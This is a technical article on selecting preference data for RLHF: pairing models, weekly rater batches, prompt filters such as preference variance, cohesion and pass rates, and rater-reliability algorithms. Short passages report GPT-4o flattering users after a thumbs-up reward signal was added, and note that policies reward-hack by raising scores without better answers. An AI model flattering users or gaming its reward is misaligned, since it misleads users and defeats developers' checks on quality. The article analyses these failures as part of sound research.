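Ai2 says it chose delta learning partly because Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time produced long reasoning before an answer. Delta learning needs only two models and fits easily into an existing DPO pipeline. It also avoids almost all the practical difficulties of active selection. A team can use a fixed rule to generate every pair before training starts, so it doesn't have to maintain an ensemble, wait for raters or update a selection rule as the policy changes. Staff overlap probably helped the method spread too, since Hamish Ivison worked on Tülu 3, the delta learning paper and Olmo 3.

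### When size is a poor substitute for a judge

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the two models' answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. A developer whose gap is already past that point would gain little from a larger one. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the model being trained worse than it was before training. The team suspects that both answers were much better than that model's own, and that DPO therefore taught it to avoid good behaviour.

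The plateau may not apply to reasoning models. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. They used the same weak model for all the rejected answers and increasingly strong models for the preferred ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and programming scores kept improving. They then had a judge model rate the reasoning in each pair and kept the pairs with the largest gaps between ratings. Training on 5,000 of these pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500, although the judge had to score the answers first.

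The most serious objection to using only two models is that they differ in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that anyone who looks at a single feature f, such as bullet points, can guess the preferred answer with accuracy

½ + ½|p₊(f) − p₋(f)|

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of each model's answers that have the feature. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the winner 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. DPO can then teach the policy to copy the large model's formatting instead of its better reasoning.

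Their measurements suggest this is a real problem. When Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B answered with their reasoning mode off, the preferred answer was longer in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 55.3% in a dataset that drew answers from many models and used a judge. For the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training on the judged dataset raised the average score by 4.8 points, while training on data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than single pairs for three of four student models, but much worse results than the judged data.

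Geng and colleagues had found the opposite with the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where data from a single pair of Qwen models worked as well as the judged data. The two teams used different student models, model pairs and benchmarks, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement. For Olmo 3's chat model, Ai2 supplemented the size-based pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model, which brought further gains. It also capped the difference in length between some paired answers at 100 tokens.

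### Weekly batches and training rounds

Human labelling takes weeks to organise and carry out. In the 2022 paper, Anthropic describes a roughly weekly cycle in which its latest policies supplied new answers, raters compared them, and the team retrained on both old and new labels. Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding raters, who became faster with practice.

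This growth could have suited active selection, because the first seven batches contained about 280,000 comparisons, enough to train a reward model that could help choose the other 1.1 million. But an algorithm would have had to choose very large batches without feedback. The DeepMind system that updates after every 64 comparisons would have updated nearly 3,900 times during Llama 2's last batch, while Meta trained only five main versions of the policy over the whole project.

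Raters need to compare answers from the current model because reward models become unreliable on text unlike their training data. Meta therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest Llama 2 models before each new round of tuning. For Llama 3, it trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but mainly used the latest batches for DPO. In his Interconnects post, Lambert writes that his former team at Hugging Face, working on a small contract, tried to reuse one model's preference data for another and failed.

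Olmo 3 complicates this argument, since Qwen models generated both answers in its reasoning pairs and DPO still helped. On-policy data probably matters most when a reward model must score the policy's own answers. Olmo's DPO stage had no separate reward model, and a later reinforcement learning stage trained the policy on its own answers.

A round with an outside vendor, as Lambert and Meta describe it, goes roughly like this:

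1. The developer and vendor agree on detailed guidelines, including priorities and difficult cases. The vendor may schedule its workforce weeks ahead, so the developer can't easily postpone if its model is late.
2. The developer makes one or more models available, and raters start comparing their answers.
3. The vendor delivers a batch each week. The first few are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of them.
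4. The developer checks the data and sends feedback to the raters. Meta also made Llama 3's prompts harder as the model improved.
5. The developer retrains the reward model and policy, tests them, and makes the new models available to raters.

In a six-week contract, a team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert warns that an inexperienced team may reach the last weeks without any improvement and still have to collect comparisons from models it doesn't trust. Collecting the data in several short rounds reduces this risk because the team can find problems before all the data arrives.

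This schedule can't easily accommodate a selection algorithm that breaks or runs late. If the ensemble isn't ready when a shift begins, the raters still need something to compare, and a random pair of answers is always available. A team could keep random pairs as a fallback, but it would then have to maintain two collection systems.

### Comparisons from users

A company with a popular product can also collect preferences from its users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers. Lambert reproduces an example in which the two answers have very similar content, so the choice reveals little. Developers may use such choices for training or only to evaluate new models.

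Users choose the prompts and whether to respond. The developer can still decide which conversations receive a second answer, which models write the two answers, and which user responses to train on. To get more comparisons about medicine, for example, it can offer a second answer more often when users ask medical questions. A rule based on uncertainty could similarly add a second answer only where a comparison would improve the reward model. Generating that answer takes computation and interrupts the user, so such a rule would have a purpose even when the labels are free.

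The public website Chatbot Arena uses uncertainty to decide which models to compare. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024. The site used a form of near-tie rule, pairing models of similar strength more often because their order was less certain. But it used the rule to rank models, which is much easier than choosing answers for training. Fifty models form only 1,225 pairs, so the site had nearly 200 votes per pair on average, while a reward model must predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared before.

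Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without comparisons. But people who click may differ from people who don't. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, only 64% of the clicks will be positive. The developer can't correct for this without knowing how often each group clicks.

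On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It noted that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

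OpenAI's offline tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the model. Better selection of pairs might not have prevented the flattery, because people can sincerely prefer a flattering answer at first and discover only later that the advice was bad.

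## Choosing the prompts

Developers choose prompts at two stages. They first choose prompts for raters, whose comparisons train the reward model. They then choose prompts for reinforcement learning, where a reward model or an answer checker scores the policy's responses without human labels. Academic selection rules mostly concern the first stage, while companies have disclosed more about the second. The best prompts for each stage can be quite different. For example, a prompt that exposes a weakness in the reward model is worth labelling, but training the policy on it too early could teach the policy to exploit that weakness.

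### Entropy and preference variance

One simple rule picks the prompts to which the policy gives the most varied answers. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, measured this variety by the entropy of the policy's answers to a prompt x:

H(x) = −E[log π(y | x)] ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ | x)

They sampled eight answers per prompt and added up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. In each round, they ranked a few thousand randomly chosen prompts, had GPT-4 judge a pair of answers for each of the top 128, and retrained the policy on all the labels collected so far.

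Choosing prompts by entropy alone worked about as well as choosing them at random. With 512 labels, both methods gave an 84% win rate on film reviews. On Reddit summaries, entropy gave 58% and random choice 56%, with standard errors of about one point. Combining entropy with a rule for choosing pairs looked better in these experiments, but it did worse than random choice more often than not in later tests by Oh and colleagues.

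Entropy measures how much responses vary in wording, not in quality. A model can suggest hundreds of names for a cat, none clearly better than the rest, so comparing two of them teaches it little. Prompts that call for long answers also tend to score higher because entropy is summed over more tokens.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a measure that depends on quality instead. Preference variance is the variance of the Bradley–Terry probability across pairs of answers from the policy:

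PVar(x) = Var[σ(r(y) − r(y′))]

Each pair can appear in either order, so the probability p always averages ½, and its variance is the average of (p − ½)², which ranges from 0 to 0.25. The team estimated this variance by sampling five answers per prompt and scoring them with an existing reward model, so ranking the prompts required no new labels.

| Scores of the five answers | Largest gap | Preference variance |
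|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.12 |

The prompt about cat names would look like the first row. A rule based on the largest gap would rank the other two rows equally, but preference variance is higher for the last row because more of its possible pairs have a clear winner. Guo and colleagues tested both rules with two datasets and three reward models. Selecting prompts by preference variance gave a win rate one to two points higher in all six combinations.

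They also prove that a prompt's DPO gradient, which determines how much the prompt changes the policy, is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance under the policy's own implied rewards. But the proof ignores which answer was judged better and treats the preferred and rejected answers as independent draws from the policy. At the start of DPO, all the implied rewards are equal, so this variance is zero. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that DPO could never start learning. It plainly does, so the case for the rule depends on the experiments.

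In the main experiments, the team trained two models on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The highest-variance half beat the random half on 11 of 12 benchmark scores and tied on the other. The largest lead was 3.4 points, with standard errors of one to two points, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The same reward model chose the prompts and labelled the pairs, which may have favoured the high-variance prompts.

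Their best-known result comes from training Llama 3.1 8B on only the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts | 37.0% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| All prompts | 36.4% | 32.5% | 28.8% |

Guo and colleagues say that training on the 10% of the data with the highest preference variance worked better than training on the full dataset. The gaps are between 0.6 and 1.8 points, about the size of the standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that a tenth of the data did about as well as all of it. This result may have little to do with preference variance, because the team did not train a model on a random 10% for comparison.

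They also wrongly describe the labels as human. The labels come from *UltraFeedback* (2023), and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains that GPT-4 scored the answers in that dataset. The experiment therefore does not show how the rule would work when people disagree.

*AIR* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It collected five answers to each prompt from a varied pool of models and had a judge model score them from 0 to 9. DPO training on prompts where the scores had a variance of 1.5 or less beat training on higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Adding this filter to the rest of the recipe raised the average score across benchmarks from 44.6 to 45.7.

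The two findings may be compatible, though neither team tried the other's setup. A variance of 1.5 is a standard deviation of about 1.2, so two answers to one of these "low-variance" prompts still typically differ by a point or two. The answers also came from different sources. A wide spread among one policy's answers means that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, so it has something to learn, whereas a wide spread among answers from many models may only mean that a weak model failed. He and colleagues found that gaps of four points or more made worse training pairs than gaps of two or three. This fits the explanation but is hard to reconcile with the success of the quality-gap rules in the 30-model experiment.

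### Covering different kinds of prompt

A rule that scores each prompt separately can fill a whole batch with one topic. If a reward model is weak on tax law, the 100 prompts with the highest uncertainty might all be about tax. Labelling ten of them might be enough to fix most of that weakness, but the scores don't change until the model is retrained, and by then the raters have labelled all 100.

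Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, added a term to prevent this. They represent each prompt by its embedding, a list of numbers from a language model that places prompts with similar meanings close together. Their algorithm, BAL-PM, then picks the prompt x and pair of answers with the highest value of

U(x, y, y′) + w · H(prompts already chosen, plus x)

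Here U is the information gain from the BALD rule, computed with an ensemble, and w is a weight. H is the entropy of the chosen prompts in embedding space, which increases most when x comes from a region with few chosen prompts. After each pick, the algorithm recounts neighbours to update H, which takes little compute. It doesn't update U until raters have labelled the batch and the ensemble has been retrained.

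The team tested the rule on stored human comparisons of summaries. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, to predict people's choices equally well. The team says an earlier attempt by Gleave and Irving, which used BALD without a diversity term, found no benefit over random selection. The BAL-PM results are better evidence than a simulation because the labels came from people. But both datasets cover only summarisation, and the team measured how accurately the preference model predicted choices, not the quality of a policy trained with it.

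Other algorithms rely on uncertainty alone. For example, the practical version of the algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) selects the prompts and response pairs with the highest uncertainty for each batch.

A selection method can also aim for coverage without estimating uncertainty. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method that chooses instruction examples by crediting each one for the reference prompts it is the first to cover. If the reference set contains geography, mathematics and history, the method covers all three before it adds more of any one. A rule based on average similarity might choose only examples from the most common subject.

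Some evidence suggests that breadth matters for preference data too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained a separate model on the UltraFeedback prompts from each original source. Every source gave the best result in at least one test category, so dropping any of them might have worsened results in some categories.

### Apple's cohesion method

The clearest disclosed case of a company using an algorithm to choose prompts is in the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. In its account of reinforcement learning, Apple (2025) describes roughly the following steps:

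1. Apple collected a large volume of preference data and trained its main reward model. The training also used grades that raters gave to individual answers.
2. It checked random samples of the data and found that raters' preferences differed on about 20–30% of them. The prompts in question were usually subjective, difficult or obscure, and raters also tended to find it hard to judge how helpful the answers were.
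3. It trained a separate reward model, which it used only for selecting prompts, with extra heads to capture what Apple calls cohesion.
4. It searched the semantic neighbourhood of each prompt, meaning the prompts closest to it in meaning, and kept those with the highest cohesion scores.
5. The policy practised on the selected prompts during reinforcement learning, and the main reward model scored its answers.

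This is similar to the rate of disagreement between researchers in OpenAI's Reddit project.

Cohesion has two parts. Ranking cohesion is high when raters' preferences match the order implied by the model's predictions of helpfulness. If raters prefer answer A, and the model predicts a helpfulness of 4 for A and 2 for B, the two agree. Conversely, helpfulness cohesion is high when raters' helpfulness grades match those implied by the predicted rewards. Both parts measure agreement between raters and a model, so they measure agreement among raters only indirectly. A prompt on which all the raters agree could still score badly if the model's predictions are wrong.

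Searching by neighbourhood probably keeps the prompts varied. If Apple had taken the highest-scoring prompts overall, it might have ended up with mostly factual questions, because people agree about those more easily than about poems. Taking the best prompts from each neighbourhood also leaves room for the clearest poetry prompts. Meta pruned Llama 3's fine-tuning data in a similar way. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it grouped similar dialogues, ranked the dialogues in each group by quality times difficulty, and went down each list keeping only those sufficiently different from the ones it had already kept. Apple does not specify the size of a neighbourhood or how it combines the two cohesion scores, so others can't reproduce the method exactly.

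Apple reports gains of 4% on Arena Hard, 7% on AlpacaEval, 10% on a test of agents, 7% on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 5% on Math500. In human evaluations, overall satisfaction rose by 1.3–2.0%, depending on the locale. These gains are relative to the previous version of Apple's text-only prompt set, so they don't isolate the effect of cohesion. The new set may also have differed in topic, language or difficulty. Apple would have needed to train the same model on prompts chosen at random from the same candidates to separate these effects, and it reports no such test.

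### When to look for agreement and when to look for doubt

Apple's rule of selecting prompts where its reward model and the raters agree seems to contradict most of the academic work. BAL-PM, for example, selects prompts where the reward model is unsure. The difference makes sense because Apple was choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, when the reward model no longer changes and the policy learns from wrong scores as readily as from correct ones.

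Suppose the reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly on one kind of prompt and 55% on another. Out of 100 pairs of the first kind, it pushes the policy in the right direction 95 times and in the wrong direction 5 times, a net gain of 90. For the second kind, the net gain is only 10. The first kind is therefore better for training the policy. Money for labels may be better spent on the second kind, but only if more labels would make the reward model more accurate.

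| Situation | Send to raters? | Use in reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree and the reward model predicts them well | Little to learn | Yes |
| Raters agree, but the reward model has seen few similar prompts | Yes | Not until the reward model improves |
| Raters disagree because they want different things | Only to establish that they disagree | A single score is a poor guide |

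A developer could therefore use both rules in the same cycle, selecting prompts for raters by uncertainty and prompts for policy training by cohesion. If the developer used cohesion for both, the reward model would get few new labels on the prompts it handles badly, and those prompts would keep failing the filter.

Even where it is appropriate, a filter for agreement can remove too many hard prompts. When Meta kept only the Llama 3 coding examples that a judge model gave a perfect score, benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. Meta recovered the lost performance by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Meta was filtering fine-tuning data rather than prompts for reinforcement learning, but Apple's filter could have the same side effect because it targets a kind of disagreement that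 is more common on difficult prompts.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used a rule closer to preference variance for Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance took prompts for reinforcement learning from its preference dataset, had strong internal models write several answers to each, and scored the answers with its latest reward model. It kept only prompts whose highest score was far enough above the average.

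This is slightly different from variance. Suppose five answers to a prompt score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The best is 0.12 above the average. If the scores are instead 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the variance is the same but the best is 0.48 above the average. The rule therefore favours prompts on which a good answer is possible but rare. Then, early in reinforcement learning, ByteDance also reduced the number of prompts on which the reward and the policy's distance from its starting point both rose quickly. It took this as a sign that those prompts were too easy.

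*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives another reason to filter prompts. Adding new prompts to an original set of one million did not improve the policy. The team found that higher reward scores went with more severe reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving better answers, so it selected the new prompts with low scores. It first normalised the scores within each subject so that a subject with generally low scores would not dominate the selection.

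### Topics, users and difficulty

Most of the other disclosed methods are simpler, with people deciding what the data should contain. The most common is a topic quota, which fixes how many prompts come from each subject or language. ByteDance kept the prompts for its human comparisons balanced across visual abilities. For reinforcement learning, it trained a model to tag each prompt with an ability, then used the tags to even out a heavily skewed mix. Apple sampled English and multilingual datasets in a ratio of 80 to 20.

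Meta publishes the resulting shares for Llama 3, but not whether it set them in advance.

| Subject | Share of human comparisons | Share of fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Coding | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Exam-like questions and long documents | No separate category | 8.3% |

Meta's human comparisons are much more concentrated in general English than its fine-tuning data. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that software can test code and check calculations, so human judgement is more useful on subjects without such tests.

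Meta also trained a small Llama model to sort data into broad subjects, such as mathematical reasoning, and narrow ones, such as geometry and trigonometry. In each round, Meta adjusted the mix of topics, complexity and quality to improve results on a wide range of benchmarks. This crudely resembles active selection, except that staff looked at benchmark results for whole subjects instead of using an algorithm to rank individual prompts.

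Meta also controlled the difficulty of prompts. As Llama 3 improved, Meta had raters use more complex prompts in areas where the model lagged. For Llama 2, it had collected more multi-turn conversations to increase complexity. Harder prompts may partly offset the growing share of near-ties that Meta saw with Llama 2. To estimate difficulty in its fine-tuning data, Meta had Llama 3 count the separate intentions in a prompt and rate dialogues on a three-point scale. Neither measure requires the model to attempt the task, so both can miss a short question that is very hard.

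Developers can also sample prompts from user traffic, though OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how they choose which conversations to use. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives one of the more specific accounts. Most of its 1.25 million prompts came from public datasets, and a smaller number were real queries from online chat platforms. Apple says it does not use its users' interactions to train its foundation models.

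Traffic shows what people ask, but a random sample includes each topic only as often as people ask about it. If 0.5% of queries concern drug interactions, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 100, which may be too few for a subject where errors are dangerous. A quota fixes this by including more of these queries than their natural share, but an average over the data no longer represents the average user.

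### Pass-rate filters

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can choose prompts by how often the model already succeeds on them. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe this kind of filter in far more detail than any method for choosing human comparisons.

The reason for it is clearest in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that has the policy attempt each prompt several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each attempt gets an advantage of

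(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With eight attempts, the results are as follows:

| Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | None are correct | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
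| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | None are wrong |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, and the group gives the policy no signal. This resembles a preference variance of zero. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01.

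Dropping the useless prompts saves the computation of generating and checking attempts at them. It doesn't save labels, because the developer needs the answer key before it can measure a pass rate, and no rater judges the attempts. A company's use of a pass-rate filter is therefore not evidence that it selects human comparisons in a similar way.

Developers set different limits. *Seed1.5-VL* used the filter for science and mathematics questions with images. *P1-VL* (2026) describes a model for physics olympiad problems. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a model for scientific tasks.

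| Project | Attempts per prompt | Prompts removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* | 16 | Never solved, or solved more than 75% of the time |
| *P1-VL* | 72 | Solved more than 70% of the time |
| *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* | Several | Those outside the range from 12.5% to 87.5% |

With eight attempts, the limits in the last row would correspond to one and seven correct answers. Filters can remove a large share of the data. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes selecting 53,000 training prompts from a pool of 200,000.

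Prompts with no successes are the hardest to deal with. Some are too difficult for now, and others have a mistake in the question or the answer key. *P1-VL* assumes they include both kinds and tries to turn them into usable tasks instead of discarding them. A prompt can also show no successes because the model made too few attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of 8 attempts 66% of the time, all of 16 attempts 44% of the time, and all of 72 attempts only 2.5% of the time. But generating 72 attempts takes as much computation as generating the attempts for nine training passes with groups of eight, so a filter this careful can use more computation than it saves.

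Developers can choose prompts with less compute. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) points out that a developer can stop testing a prompt as soon as the result is certain, since one success is enough to show that it is solvable. For tasks that involve many web searches, the team had a strong model answer from memory and kept the questions it seldom got right. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) examines selectors that don't measure solve rates. These selectors tended to pick difficult prompts, including many that the policy had never solved, which were useless until the policy first solved them.

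A fixed filter also goes out of date, because problems that were hard at the start become easy as the policy improves. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), most of the prompts that looked promising from past results but failed a fresh check had become relatively easy. One solution is dynamic sampling, which was introduced by the training method DAPO. It discards groups of attempts with identical rewards during training and generates more until the batch is full. This keeps the filter current, but generating the discarded attempts uses compute. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning* instead filters prompts in advance, then filters the remaining ones again with later versions of the model.

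*Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) argues for giving prompts different weights at every training step instead of removing them. In its tests on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, a method that rejected prompts during training averaged 42.5%, compared with 46.7% for uniform sampling. Filters fixed before training did slightly better than no filter, but their gains levelled off.

Measured difficulty can also vary from one training run to another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared which of 1,023 prompts five runs flagged as unlearnable. At least one run flagged 404, but all five agreed on only 218. Removing those 218 cut the number of prompts by 21% but the usable training signal by only 5%, because the policy never solved most of them and they would have contributed nothing to GRPO training anyway. Removing all 404 cut the signal by 28%. The team then trained five models under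 each of five removal schemes and found no clear difference in accuracy, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences below about 0.6 points.

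## Choosing the raters

Once a developer has a prompt and two answers, it must decide who should compare them. A lawyer may easily pick the better of two answers about a contract, while someone without legal training might do little better than guess. Most selection algorithms treat every label as if it came from the same person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that well-known RLHF papers from OpenAI and Anthropic made the same assumption, even though raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

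Researchers, including several at UC Berkeley, have developed algorithms that choose a rater for each comparison. Public evidence suggests that labs and their vendors instead select raters when hiring, and remove them when checks find a problem.

### A model of rater reliability

The algorithms assume that all raters want the same thing but differ in how reliably they choose it. Every answer i has a hidden utility U(i), which is the same for everyone. Each rater has a rationality β, which controls how closely their choices follow it:

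P(i preferred to j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))) = σ(β(U(i) − U(j)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap multiplied by β. This β is unrelated to the one in DPO, which sets the strength of a penalty. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better answer. "Rationality" here includes expertise, attention and care, because the formula describes only how often someone makes mistakes. Raters can also differ in cost.

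Suppose the utility gap between two answers is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the developer starts with one bit of uncertainty about which is better.

| Rater's β | Chance of picking the better answer | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.47 |

By this measure, a label from the rater with β = 2 is worth about eleven times the price of one from the rater with β = 0.5. The ratio is similar if a developer collects more of the cheaper labels instead. Each choice multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by exp(β), so one choice by a rater with β = 2 counts as much as a four-vote lead among raters with β = 0.5. A developer who kept asking those raters until either answer led by four votes would need about 12 votes on average.

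The obvious rule is to ask whoever has the highest β for the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this rule on two simulated control tasks with four simulated raters, each an expert on a different part of the task. Choosing raters this way rather than at random raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 for a walking figure and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each version five times, and the pole results varied so much between runs that only the walking result is convincing.

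The algorithm also knew each rater's β for every query. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this would not be feasible with real people, whose expertise an algorithm can't observe directly. They also point out that some comparisons fall outside every rater's expertise, so even the best available rater is unreliable on them.

### When a less reliable rater is more informative

The most reliable rater is not always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a rater's mistakes can reveal the size of the utility gap between two answers. For example, if the developer already knows which answer is better, but the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 4, a rater's mistakes can help show which it is.

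| Rater's β | Picks the better answer if the gap is 2 | Picks the better answer if the gap is 4 | Information about the gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 0.026 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 0.008 |

The rater with β = 2 almost always gives the same answer, so the label provides little information about the size of the gap. The rater with β = 0.5 now provides more than three times as much.

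Barnett and colleagues proposed a greedy rule that calculates how each rater's possible choices would change the reward estimate, then selects the rater whose next label would leave the smallest expected error. They simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 queries, the rule estimated the rewards more accurately than choosing raters at random or always choosing the most rational one. It first selected raters with a high β, to determine which restaurants were better, and later those with a lower β, to determine by how much.

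This works only if people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes, more often on close calls than on obvious ones. If the gap is 4 and a rater with β = 2 gets distracted and clicks at random on 10% of comparisons, the rater would pick the worse answer about 5% of the time. An algorithm using the formula would then estimate the gap at about 1.5. The greedy rule also doesn't account for cost and requires every rater's β in advance.

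### Active Teacher Selection

Freedman and colleagues added costs and the option of not asking anyone, in a problem they call the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees the reward from each choice. In a hidden utility bandit, it sees which item it receives but not how much the item is worth. At each step, it can either choose an arm or pay a rater to compare two items.

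In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a student, who reads a paper from the chosen one. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The system therefore has to learn how much the student prefers applications to benchmarks, not just that they do, and a less reliable rater can help with this.

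Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), repeats four steps:

1. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible set of utilities and each possible mix of papers at the conferences.
2. A planner draws possibilities from this belief and simulates many sequences of future actions, including questions to each rater.
3. ATS takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward after costs, whether that is recommending a conference or asking a particular rater.
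4. It updates the belief using the paper it observed or the rater's choice.

The planner decides when to ask as well as whom to ask. A question is worthwhile only if the answer could improve later recommendations enough to outweigh the downsides of asking, which include giving up a recommendation to ask it.

The team tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, each with three simulated professors whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. ATS earned more than schemes that explored for a fixed number of steps and then settled on one conference. When ATS chose when to ask but a random professor answered, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

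The setup of these comparisons favours ATS. The fixed schemes always asked the professor with β = 0.01, who would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 51.7% of the time. Random selection drew from three professors, two of whom gave almost useless answers. A simple entrance test would have excluded both, so the experiment doesn't show how much ATS would add among raters who had already passed one.

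In another test, the team simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial in which the "raters" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. More reliable tests cost more. ATS identified the better vaccine while using few tests. But a system that assigned patients at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average, because it had no testing costs. The total reward didn't fully reflect the purpose of a vaccine trial, since this system scored well without finding out which vaccine worked.

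Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. If a rater picks the better of two items with probability p, then

β × utility gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

If one rater picks it 62% of the time and another 88% of the time, the results are 0.5 and 2. The second rater's β is four times the first's, and calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing the gap. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 after they were rescaled to make the larger one 1. The typical error was therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a competent rater from someone guessing but too large to rank two good raters.

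ATS is far from ready for use with language models. It tracks probabilities over a short list of possible utilities for three items, whereas a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt. The team suggests that an ensemble could approximate these probabilities, but has not tested this.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a system that estimates raters' reliability during training instead of beforehand. Simulated raters mark an agent's actions as right or wrong, and the system gives more weight to raters who have been more consistent. It asks only about the actions it is least sure of. The agents learned faster in most of the tests, which used simple games and a simulator of blood glucose control. The system weighs answers only after receiving them, so it can still waste queries on unreliable raters.

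### Choosing the pair and the rater together

The algorithms from Barnett's and Freedman's teams choose a rater but select items at random. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a D-optimal design to choose both at once. They also let β vary by topic, so a rater can be reliable on music and unreliable on economics.

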